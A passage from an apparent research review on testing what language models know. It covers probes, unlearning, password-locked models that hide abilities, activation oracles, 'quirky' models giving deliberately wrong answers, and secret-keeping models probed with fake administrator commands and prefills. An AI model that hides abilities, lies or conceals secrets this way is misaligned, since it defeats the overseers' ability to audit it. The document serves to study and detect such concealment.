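| Country of citizenship | 0.0 | 47.1 | 10.0 |
| Religion | 0.6 | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| Continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 |

For citizenship, the learned prompt mostly removed the obstacle in "x is y citizen", much as ten few-shot examples had. For continents, 72.3% of the test answers are Antarctica, so a prompt that makes BERT output "Antarctica" every time would nearly triple the handwritten prompt's score. For birthplaces, training on 800 facts didn't help.

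Testing a method on a random network can also understate how much it learns from the training facts. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on random weights. With the real BERT, its prompt for the position a person held was "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated", followed by the gap, and BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test. AutoPrompt had found words that BERT associates with bishops, which it couldn't do in a network without any associations. Very small changes to a prompt can have a similar effect. When another method changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", "bishop" went from 9.5% of BERT's answers to 50.9%, while the correct share was 27.3%.

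Zhong and colleagues therefore also split LAMA by whether a fact was predictable from the training data. They called a fact easy if the name-based classifier, or either of two BERT models with partly or fully randomised weights, could predict it after training. OptiPrompt raised the score from 41.5% to 75.6% on the 10,546 easy facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the 23,493 hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is decent evidence that the prompt brought out facts BERT had stored, although Zhong and colleagues note that some other method might predict those facts from the training data too.

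A comparison model would be a better control than a random network, because a learned prompt could exploit the comparison model's knowledge of words and names as well as the target's.

### Control tasks for probes

If a probe can read a property from a model's activations, the activations may represent that property, or the probe may have learned to compute it from something simpler in them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe could learn by itself.

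They worked with parts of speech. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be an adjective and "ran" always a preposition. Grammar is no help with these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They define

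$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 units could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Low selectivity shows only that this probe could have scored well without the information, which ELMo may still contain.

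Selectivity can also change a comparison between parts of a model. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the output of an untrained network given ELMo's word vectors, so accuracy alone suggests that the second layer learned very little about grammar. But selectivity was 31.4 points for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Individual words were harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe probably relied more on grammatical information there.

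Experimenters have to adapt this control before using it to test knowledge of facts. It works for parts of speech because the same words appear in both the training and the test sentences. If a probe is trained on some composers and tested on others, and each composer gets a random city, no probe can do better than chance on the new composers, so every probe will look selective. The random labels have to depend on something that appears in both groups and that the probe might exploit, such as first names. The experimenter could give every Francesco one random city and every Antonio another. A probe that learns those labels can read first names from the activations, so it might also be using the names to guess real birthplaces.

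*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the second control, so they were detecting more than position. Their scores were higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

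*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that consists of a learned prompt. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right and was the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, whereas the paper's other tests had found the opposite. The paper questions the measure's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, since the model's own representations may make those labels easier to learn.

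### Training the model on other facts

Training the model changes its weights, so it can add knowledge more easily than training a prompt or a probe can. Zhong and colleagues' results show that using different facts for training and testing isn't enough. The two sets must also be independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help anyone guess the other.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this idea to find out whether unlearning deletes facts or only hides them. Their test has four steps:

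- choose a set of independent facts that the model knows;
- apply an unlearning method to all of them;
- retrain the model on a randomly chosen part of the set, called T;
- test it on the rest, called V.

One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Retraining on the dates of other events can teach the model to answer questions about dates again, but it shouldn't teach the model this date. If the model now answers "1948", and does as well on the other facts in V, the information was probably still in its weights.

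They tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods and three sets of real facts, including dates of major 20th-century events. Each time they retrained on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested on another 157. They report the results as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}.$$

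As long as unlearning hadn't badly damaged the model's other abilities, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so most of the facts had apparently been hidden rather than removed.

The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. In an invented example, the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, for a recovery rate of 88%. With four answer options, a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 31%. Under the earlier formula for guessing, the original and unlearned models know an estimated 73% and 61% of the answers. This lowers the recovery rate to about 83% but doesn't change the conclusion.

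It matters more whether the facts were independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger made a fourth set by pairing invented names with random birth years, and retrained a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score on V was 31.2%. That is a little above chance, but they estimate an uncertainty of up to 5.5 points, and the best score from several training runs tends to be partly luck. This confirms that retraining didn't teach the model the invented people's birth years. They had no comparable model for the real facts, so the interpretation of the 88% depends on their judgement that knowing when some events happened doesn't help to date others.

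Deeb and Roger also tested whether the method could find knowledge that they knew was in the model. They taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays stayed the same. Accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%.

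A failure to recover the facts would have been harder to interpret. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't bring back the others. Facts learned in brief extra training may also be easier to erase. When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays in the ordinary way, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, which may be little better than guessing. They warn that tests based on such facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

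### Abilities too large to teach in one example

Independent facts are harder to find for abilities than for birthdays. Deeb and Roger say their method can't test whether a model has lost the ability to write code, because one programming problem teaches a good deal about the next. Researchers can instead measure how many examples a model needs before it performs well. One solved problem can't contain everything a programmer knows, so if a model that programs poorly starts to program well after a single example, it must have known most of what it needed already.

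Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested this on models with known hidden abilities. They trained each model to perform well when its prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good performance by training the models further without the password.

They distinguish possessing an ability from exhibiting it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For instance, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt isn't.

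For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. More good demonstrations brought the models close to the level they reached with the password on the programming and mathematics tasks. Training on one easily recognisable group of problems also restored performance on others, which is hard to explain as new learning.

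The experiment includes a rough control. The weaker model that the locked one imitated had itself trained on good solutions to about 380 of the coding problems, a tenth of the total, and it still wrote poor code. This kind of training evidently doesn't teach programming to a model that lacks the ability. But the weaker model was much smaller, so it may have learned less from each example.

Recovery was less dramatic on MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions, where it took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full written solution gives the model more information than a single letter. Poor demonstrations also left the models below their hidden level, however many the researchers used. A small gain from training is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, especially since *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues,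 2025) has introduced another way to build test models, designed to make their hidden abilities harder to elicit.

### Counting the bits

"Too few examples to teach it" is a rough argument, and recent work tries to make it exact. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how many bits of useful information a model takes from its training examples. A model that gives the right answer a probability of $p$ needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode it, so an answer it finds certain costs nothing and one of four equally likely options costs two bits. They add up the cost of each training answer just before the model trains on it, then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

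$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after training on $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The result is the excess description length (EDL).

Suppose two models train on the same 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits. (The figures are invented.)

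| Model | Cost of the training answers | Total (bits) | Minus 100 × 0.2 | EDL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already has the ability | 2, then 1, then 0.2 for each of the other 98 | 22.6 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Has to learn it | Falls steadily from 2 to 0.2 | 110 | 20 | 90 |

Comparing only the scores before and after training would not distinguish the two models. If the training answers were random, both models would still need 2 bits for each new answer after training, and the expected EDL would be zero however much they had memorised. Random answers are therefore a useful check on the measurement, as they are for probes. Donoway and colleagues also recommend counting only the bits in the answer itself, because learning a new format causes a burst of apparent learning early in training.

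*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant prior knowledge.

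This strengthens the argument from password-locked models, but a low EDL alone doesn't prove that the model had stored anything, because a model can also learn a short rule from very few bits. For example, a model could learn from a handful of examples that the answer to most of LAMA's continent questions is "Antarctica". Its score would improve greatly, even if it hadn't stored where any of the places are. Donoway and colleagues describe a related case, in which a single example tells a model which of many possible rules applies. EDL also depends on the training method, and it counts only the answers, so it leaves out any facts in the training questions. It is most useful when no short rule could produce the right answers.

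Another approach is to limit how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement from training the whole model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each weight uses 16 bits, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, which is very little for a broad ability. But 10,000 weights can hold 160,000 bits, in principle enough to store the answers to 80,000 four-option questions, so the 95% figure is much weaker evidence that the model already had the ability. The paper describes the method only as a potential way to distinguish revealing an existing ability from teaching a new one.

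The same arithmetic helps with learned prompts. AutoPrompt's five tokens, chosen from BERT's vocabulary of about 29,000, can carry at most 74 bits. That is too few to list the birthplaces of 900 people, but enough to pick out one common answer, such as "bishop", which takes about 15 bits. OptiPrompt's five vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers for each relation, so their size alone rules out much less.

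## Do readings of a model's activations show what the model knows?

A probe can only output labels its designer gave it, so researchers have built verbalizers, language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them or answer questions about them. If a model declines to answer where Conti was born, a verbalizer might still output the city.

But activations carry the prompt as well as any facts the model has retrieved. Suppose a target model processes the name "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti", and a verbalizer that receives the resulting activations answers that Conti was born in Florence. The target may have retrieved the city while processing the name. Or the verbalizer may have recovered only the name and supplied the city from its own stored knowledge, in which case the target might store no facts about Conti.

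### Answering from the text alone

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two verbalization methods with this problem in mind. Patchscopes inserts the activation at a single token into a second model, the verbalizer, as it processes a new prompt such as "The name of the city is ___". The verbalizer needs no further training if it is a copy of the target model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token at one layer and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

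Earlier work had evaluated LIT and Patchscopes on simple facts, such as the currency of the United States or the sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues ran six of these tasks with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer. For an input-only baseline, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama the target's input text and the question, but no activations. The baseline averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, another small open model, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

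Patchscopes came last even though the scoring favoured it. The method inserts the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn, and researchers usually mark a question correct if any of the resulting outputs contains the right answer. With Llama, the method gets 32 attempts per question.

Li and colleagues argue that the verbalizers should have beaten the baseline if they were using knowledge available only in the activations. That seems too strong here, because the target, the verbalizer and the baseline had all stored the same facts. A verbalizer that read the target's knowledge perfectly would score about the same as one that recovered the text and answered the question itself. The tie therefore doesn't show how LIT got its answers, and a high score on these tasks is not evidence that a verbalizer reads the target's knowledge.

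### Reconstructing the prompt

The baseline was given the original text, but a verbalizer gets only the activations, so Li and colleagues checked whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain the scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from the activations that the text had produced, a method they call inversion. Then they gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama.

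| What the answering model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original text | 0.64 |
| Activations of all tokens (LIT) | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from the activations of all tokens | 0.64 |
| One token's activation, up to 32 attempts (Patchscopes) | 0.38 |
| Text reconstructed from one token's activation | about 0.3 |
| One token's activation, one attempt (Patchscopes) | about 0.1 |

Recovering the prompt and answering from memory is enough to match LIT's average score, but not its score on every task. LIT scored 0.84 on athletes' sports and 0.66 on their positions, compared with 0.76 and 0.58 for the reconstructed text. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which counts only the first 20 tokens of a response and so penalises a model that gives its answer later.

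A low score can also mislead. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations with LIT, it averaged 0.08, although Ministral can answer most of these questions from the text and Llama had stored most of the answers. Ministral evidently couldn't interpret another model family's activations, so its low score doesn't measure what Llama knew.

### When the verbalizer and the target know different things

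Researchers can test whether a verbalizer reports its own knowledge or the target's by training the target on facts the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained the target, a Llama model, on their biographies and interviews. They then had verbalizers without this training read the target's activations.

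The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, each person's details fit the stereotypes associated with their name. The shuffled version reassigns the details among the people, and the fantasy version uses invented details as well as invented people. The table gives the average accuracy over the six details.

| Dataset | Text only (%) | Patchscopes (%) | LIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
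| Original | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT got 72% of the countries right on the original version, but only 3% when shuffling broke the link between names and details. When the verbalizers read a target trained on the shuffled details, their answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones it had learned. The verbalizers had never seen either set, so they must have been guessing from the names, much as BERT guessed that Daniel Ceccaldi spoke Italian.

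Patchscopes kept some of its accuracy on the shuffled version, mostly on sports and board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to chance, since there are few common sports and the method gets many attempts.

The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the invented details, but a verbalizer that has never encountered an invented food may be unable to name it even if the activations represent it. They therefore trained a verbalizer on the fantasy biographies too, using a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers for each detail. They used it to read two targets, one that had learned these facts and an ordinary Llama that hadn't.

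| Target | Patchscopes (%) | LIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Had learned the facts | 35 | 24 |
| Had never learned them | 37 | 27 |

This experiment applies the earlier comparison-model test to a verbalizer. A verbalizer that has learned the list of ten foods will be right at least a tenth of the time by guessing, so Li and colleagues are too strict when they say a faithful verbalizer should score zero on a target that doesn't know the answers. But guessing doesn't explain why the verbalizer did no better when the target knew them. A researcher who tested only the target that knew the answers could easily have concluded that the method worked.

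The experiments covered only models of about 8 billion parameters, and the activations may have contained little of what the models knew. A linear probe trained on the knowledgeable target's activations averaged only 25%. A model that has stored someone's favourite food might not retrieve it until a prompt asks about food, so the activations for the name alone may contain little information about it.

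### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a much wider range of tasks. An activation oracle learns from about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations it receives. To read a target model's activations, the researchers add them to the oracle's own at placeholder positions in a prompt, then ask a question in ordinary language.

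The researchers repeated the shuffled PersonaQA test with 100 invented people. The target received a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to name her favourite food. They had trained each oracle on the original model's activations, then used it to read a copy of that model that had learned the biographies, so the oracle couldn't have stored the answers itself.

The oracles for three open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a verbalizer without the training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Many of the answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving one of those answers would score roughly 3% to 5%. After the usual correction for guessing, with a 5% guess rate, the oracles for the open models apparently read roughly one fact in eleven.

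That improves on Li and colleagues' results with shuffled details, and it suggests that an oracle can sometimes report a fact that is in neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights. But when asked directly, the target models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about these people. An oracle's failure to find a fact is therefore very weak evidence that the target hasn't stored it.

### Same words, different states

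Much of an activation oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, so it may get good at recovering text and little else. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) looked for tasks where recovering the text wouldn't help.

In one test they gave Qwen3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. In one pair, the first prompt gave a swimming pool's length and width and the second gave only its floor area. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. The oracle received activations for those phrases alone, so any difference between the versions had to come from the model's internal state. It gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified the missing fact.

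This is a well-designed control for text recovery, but a failure could mean either that the oracle did not use information in the activations or that the activations for such bland phrases did not encode that the problem was incomplete. A probe trained on the same activations and tested on new problems would help distinguish these explanations.

The researchers also asked oracles why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, and half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. When they edited the earlier reasoning but kept the words at the reading point the same, the oracle sometimes updated its explanation correctly, but every correct update repeated a keyword from just before that point.

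A different problem arose because the oracle and the model shared knowledge. Qwen models have stored facts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and other topics that they refuse to discuss or lie about. The oracle for Qwen is a further-trained copy of Qwen, so when it reported that the model was hiding something, it could have been drawing on its own weights instead of the model's activations. Jakkli and colleagues therefore ran the oracle without any activations, and on some prompts it revealed more censored information than it had with them. The further training seems to have loosened the oracle's censorship. A conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

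Oracles did better when the task was closer to their training. The researchers shifted a model's activations towards talking like a pirate, weakly enough that the text hardly changed. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model that read only the text did not. The oracle can evidently use information that isn't in the text, although an artificial shift may be easier to detect than a stored fact.

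### Better oracles and better scoring

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that some of these failures came from the scoring. Oracles for Qwen tend to answer "No" to every yes/no question. On a test of whether a model was deferring to its user's opinion, an oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher score when "Yes" was correct than when it was wrong. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores above a randomly chosen "no" case, was 0.83.

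This explains less of the disagreement than it seems to, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC of only 0.60 for their version of the test. But they used just 20 prompts, so we can't tell from either figure how well oracles detect deference.

An oracle's performance also depends on how many tokens' activations it receives. When asked why a model was about to change course, one oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than that of a copy of the target model given the full text. So a comparison with an input-only baseline can understate the oracle's performance if it receives too few activations.

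Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. An oracle that is given activations only from the first part then gains less by recovering that part's text. This was the most effective of their changes, but the improved oracles still often make things up. The researchers say that in many settings people could learn as much by reading the target's written reasoning.

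### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Anthropic researchers took another approach. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbalizer together with a reconstructor, a model that turns a description back into an activation. If the verbalizer describes an activation $h$ with the text $z$, and the reconstructor turns $z$ into $\mathrm{AR}(z)$, the training minimises the average of

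$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2.$$

The method needs no questions with known answers. But the activation also encodes the prompt, so a verbalizer can get much of its reward by describing the prompt. Its preliminary training teaches it to do this, using summaries of the text the target has just processed. After this stage alone, the reconstructions captured about 30% to 40% of the variation between activations, and the full training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

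The descriptions also include false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might include a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details usually fit the theme, which makes them harder to spot. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) suggests that these errors may come partly from the verbalizer's learned expectations about what a text contains. In its method, one model turns the activation into a description, and another answers questions given only that description. The second model could still answer from memory, but a researcher can check whether the description contained the answer.

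Researchers can also test whether the target uses the information in a description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description said that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Any reader might guess that from the line, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. In about half of the attempts, this steered Claude's ending away from "rabbit", often to "mouse" or "house". This is good evidence that the description matched something Claude was using, however the verbalizer arrived at it.

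For stored facts, a stronger test keeps the text the same and changes only the target's weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. A verbalizer trained on the original model read the activations of all three as they processed the same message, and it gave three different answers. Text recovery can't explain the differences, because the text was the same each time and the verbalizer had never learned which copy had which word. But training a model on one narrow secret may leave an unusually strong trace in its activations, so the method might miss an ordinary fact like Conti's birthplace.

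*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues formally that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only when the activations contain something that the input doesn't, such as a secret learned in training. A test where the input already gives the answer can't show that advantage, however accurate the descriptions of the activations are.

Giving a verbalizer the target's weights doesn't guarantee success either. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle trained from a secret-keeping model rarely recovered that model's secret word. The oracle may have inherited the model's tendency not to say the word.

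### Probes for truth

A linear probe is too simple to answer a question about Conti from its own memory, so it avoids one of the problems with verbalizers. Researchers have trained such probes to separate true statements from false ones, and some describe the result as the model's belief. But the target may have recalled that a statement is true or worked it out from the prompt, and the probe may give the same reading in both cases.

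In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how much such readings depend on context. They mainly used school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest day comes in December or June. They put relevant statements, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, before a proposed answer, then removed them or replaced them with unrelated ones. In Llama 2 7B, relevant statements moved the probes' readings in the expected direction, even for probes trained only on questions without such statements.

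Unrelated statements also moved the readings. If $p(h)$ is the probe's reading for an answer on its own, $p(h; q)$ the reading after a relevant statement and $p(h; q')$ the reading after an unrelated one, the size of the error is

$$E = \frac{|p(h; q') - p(h)|}{|p(h; q) - p(h)|}.$$

A perfect probe of a perfectly consistent model would score zero. Probes trained without context averaged between about 0.8 and 1.2, so irrelevant text changed their outputs roughly as much as relevant text did. Training the probes on questions with relevant statements lowered the average to between about 0.55 and 0.7.

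An experimenter who reads a probe after a note about the Arno should therefore also try an irrelevant note, as in cue removal. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where probes could read what the model had stored before the context affected it. At every layer where the probes did better than chance, the preceding statements affected their readings.

They also used SNLI descriptions of pictures that the model had never seen. The model couldn't have stored whether the children in a particular picture were wet, yet one kind of probe was right 63% of the time even though it hardly responded to the description. It was probably using the word choices that make SNLI's second sentences predictable. A probe for truth therefore needs an input-only baseline as much as a verbalizer does.

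The truth direction seems to play a part in the model's reasoning. When Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama 2 13B's internal representation of a supporting statement towards "false", the probe's reading for the conclusion fell by up to about ten percentage points. This effect is useful for studying inference, but it also means the direction isn't specific to recalled facts.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) tested whether a probe can find the truth when a model's output is wrong. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 235 + 412 = 747.

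They trained probes on the activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. To score a probe, they used the share of the gap it recovered between a floor, from probes trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, from probes trained on the truth in Alice's prompts:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

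The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79. Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong output.

These results show that a model can represent a right answer while giving a wrong one. But for many of the questions, the model did not need to recall the answer. In the addition questions, the prompt contained both numbers, and the model is unlikely to have memorised every sum. Another task asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the prompt contains both sentences. In those tasks, the probe detected an answer that the model had worked out from its input. This can be enough for honesty research, as it was with the refund agent.

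A model has to recall a place's capital or a book's author from memory. But the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes on these two datasets, so the floor and the ceiling were close together. If the floor were 0.88 and the ceiling 0.90, an error of 0.01 in the probe's AUC would change the recovered share by 50 percentage points. Mallen and colleagues warn that the figures for both datasets are noisy. The evidence is therefore weakest for the tasks that most clearly depend on stored facts.

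Repeating the experiment with invented people would fill this gap. Researchers could first teach a model a random birthplace for each person, then train it to give wrong birthplaces whenever Bob is in the prompt. They could train a probe on some of the people, test it on the others, and run the same probe on a model that had learned to give wrong birthplaces when Bob is in the prompt but had never learned the true ones.

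## How do experiments with secret-keeping models rule out guessing?

Researchers can check an elicitation method more reliably if they plant the knowledge themselves. They train a model to know something and deny it, then test whether an auditor, usually another language model, can uncover the secret. The researchers know the right answer in advance, but the auditor might guess it from the model's behaviour, so these experiments need controls too.

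Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model and used several controls for guessing.

### Where the three secrets are

The secret-word model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The researchers trained it on 300 conversations containing hints and wrong guesses, and on 150 refusals to reveal the word. "Gold" appeared nowhere in this data, so the model had to infer it from hints about alchemists and Olympic champions. After training, the model's weights hold the secret, but anyone who reads its hints may be able to guess the word.

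The gender model gives answers that assume the user is a man or a woman, depending on the version. It was trained on 500 first-person questions with answers that fit one gender. When a user asked how much iron to take, for example, the answer was 18 mg a day in the version for female users and 8 mg in the version for male users. Cywiński and colleagues say the training data never states the user's gender, although the answer about iron for female users begins "For most women", which comes close to stating it.

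The encoded-instruction model receives its secret in the prompt, as an instruction placed next to an ordinary question and written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. One instruction tells the model to reply in the style of a telegram. The model obeys but refuses to reveal what the code means. Because the model decodes the instruction from the prompt, getting it to reveal the instruction shows that it was concealing something, but not that its weights had stored a fact.

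### Did the models learn their secrets?

A model that denies having a secret may have failed to learn one. Cywiński and colleagues therefore gave each model a task that required the secret. They asked the secret-word model to hint at any word, and GPT-4 rated how clearly the hint pointed to the planted word. The gender model answered 400 two-option questions, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The encoded-instruction model had to follow 20 instructions that it hadn't seen in training.

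The researchers gave the same tasks to the original models, which had not been trained to keep secrets. These models performed at or near chance, so the tasks didn't give the secrets away, and the original models didn't already behave like the secret-keeping ones.

They then told the original models the secret in the prompt, for instance by adding "I am a female" to each question. These models' scores give an upper bound, because a difficult task or a harsh grader would lower the score even of a model that has the secret. The secret-keeping models scored about as well, which is good evidence that they had learned the secret and could use it.

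### What the auditor can guess from the transcript

The auditor was Gemma 3 4B, a small model, except on the encoded instructions, where the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B because it can't decode Base64. In the baseline condition, the auditor saw one prompt and the secret-keeping model's reply. In other conditions, it also saw words or short descriptions that one of four methods had extracted from a model's activations. The auditor had one guess at a word or a gender. It had five guesses at an instruction, and its score was the similarity between the real instruction and the closest guess.

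The table gives the results for ordinary prompts, such as "Hint me". Ranges cover the four methods.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word (%) | User's gender (%) | Encoded instruction (similarity out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 42.1 | 51.8 | 23.7 |
| Transcript and readouts from the secret-keeping model | 62.4–85.1 | 55.7–85.4 | 18.5–48.8 |
| Transcript and readouts from the original model | 8.9–29.9 | 42.4–51.5 | 6.0–27.4 |

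The auditor guessed the secret word from a single hint 42% of the time. This isn't surprising, since one hint described a metal that is also a color and that alchemists believed would keep them young. The best readout reached 85%, which is 43 percentage points higher, so reporting only the 85% would overstate its contribution.

Giving the auditor readouts from the original model tests whether extra text helps regardless of its source. If a method tended to produce words like "gold" for any model, or if the auditor simply did better with more to read, these readouts should have helped too. For the secret word, they lowered the auditor's score, apparently because irrelevant words misled it. The transcript-only score is therefore a fairer baseline than the score with these readouts, which would make the best method's gain look like 55 points or more. The original model's readouts helped only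 with the encoded instructions, and only slightly, because Llama can already decode some Base64.

The original model is an imperfect comparison because it never learned the guessing game. A copy with a different secret word would be closer. But Cywiński and colleagues averaged their results over models with three different words, so a method that always suggested "gold" would have been right for only one of them.

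The gender results have a similar safeguard, because they average a male and a female version. Suppose an auditor with no information answers "female" with probability $q$. Its average accuracy is

$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2},$$

whatever the value of $q$. No habit of guessing can raise the score above 50%, so the best readout's 85% can't come from an auditor that favours one gender.

The positions where the researchers read the activations also make it much more likely that the information came from the weights. For the secret word, they used the markers that open the model's turn, which come before the hint. Activations there can't depend on text the model hasn't written yet, so the readout couldn't have picked up "gold" from the hint. For the user's gender, they used words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question.

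### Questions that lead to refusals

Cywiński and colleagues also asked the models directly for their secrets, using prompts such as a fake administrator's command. The models usually refused, and a refusal gives the auditor no hint.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word (%) | User's gender (%) | Encoded instruction (similarity out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 1.1 | 50.5 | 13.4 |
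| Transcript and readouts from the secret-keeping model | 1.4–4.1 | 57.9–87.0 | 21.4–52.2 |
| Transcript and text the model continued from a prefill (two methods) | 4.3–7.2 | 95.5–97.7 | 95.9–96.8 |

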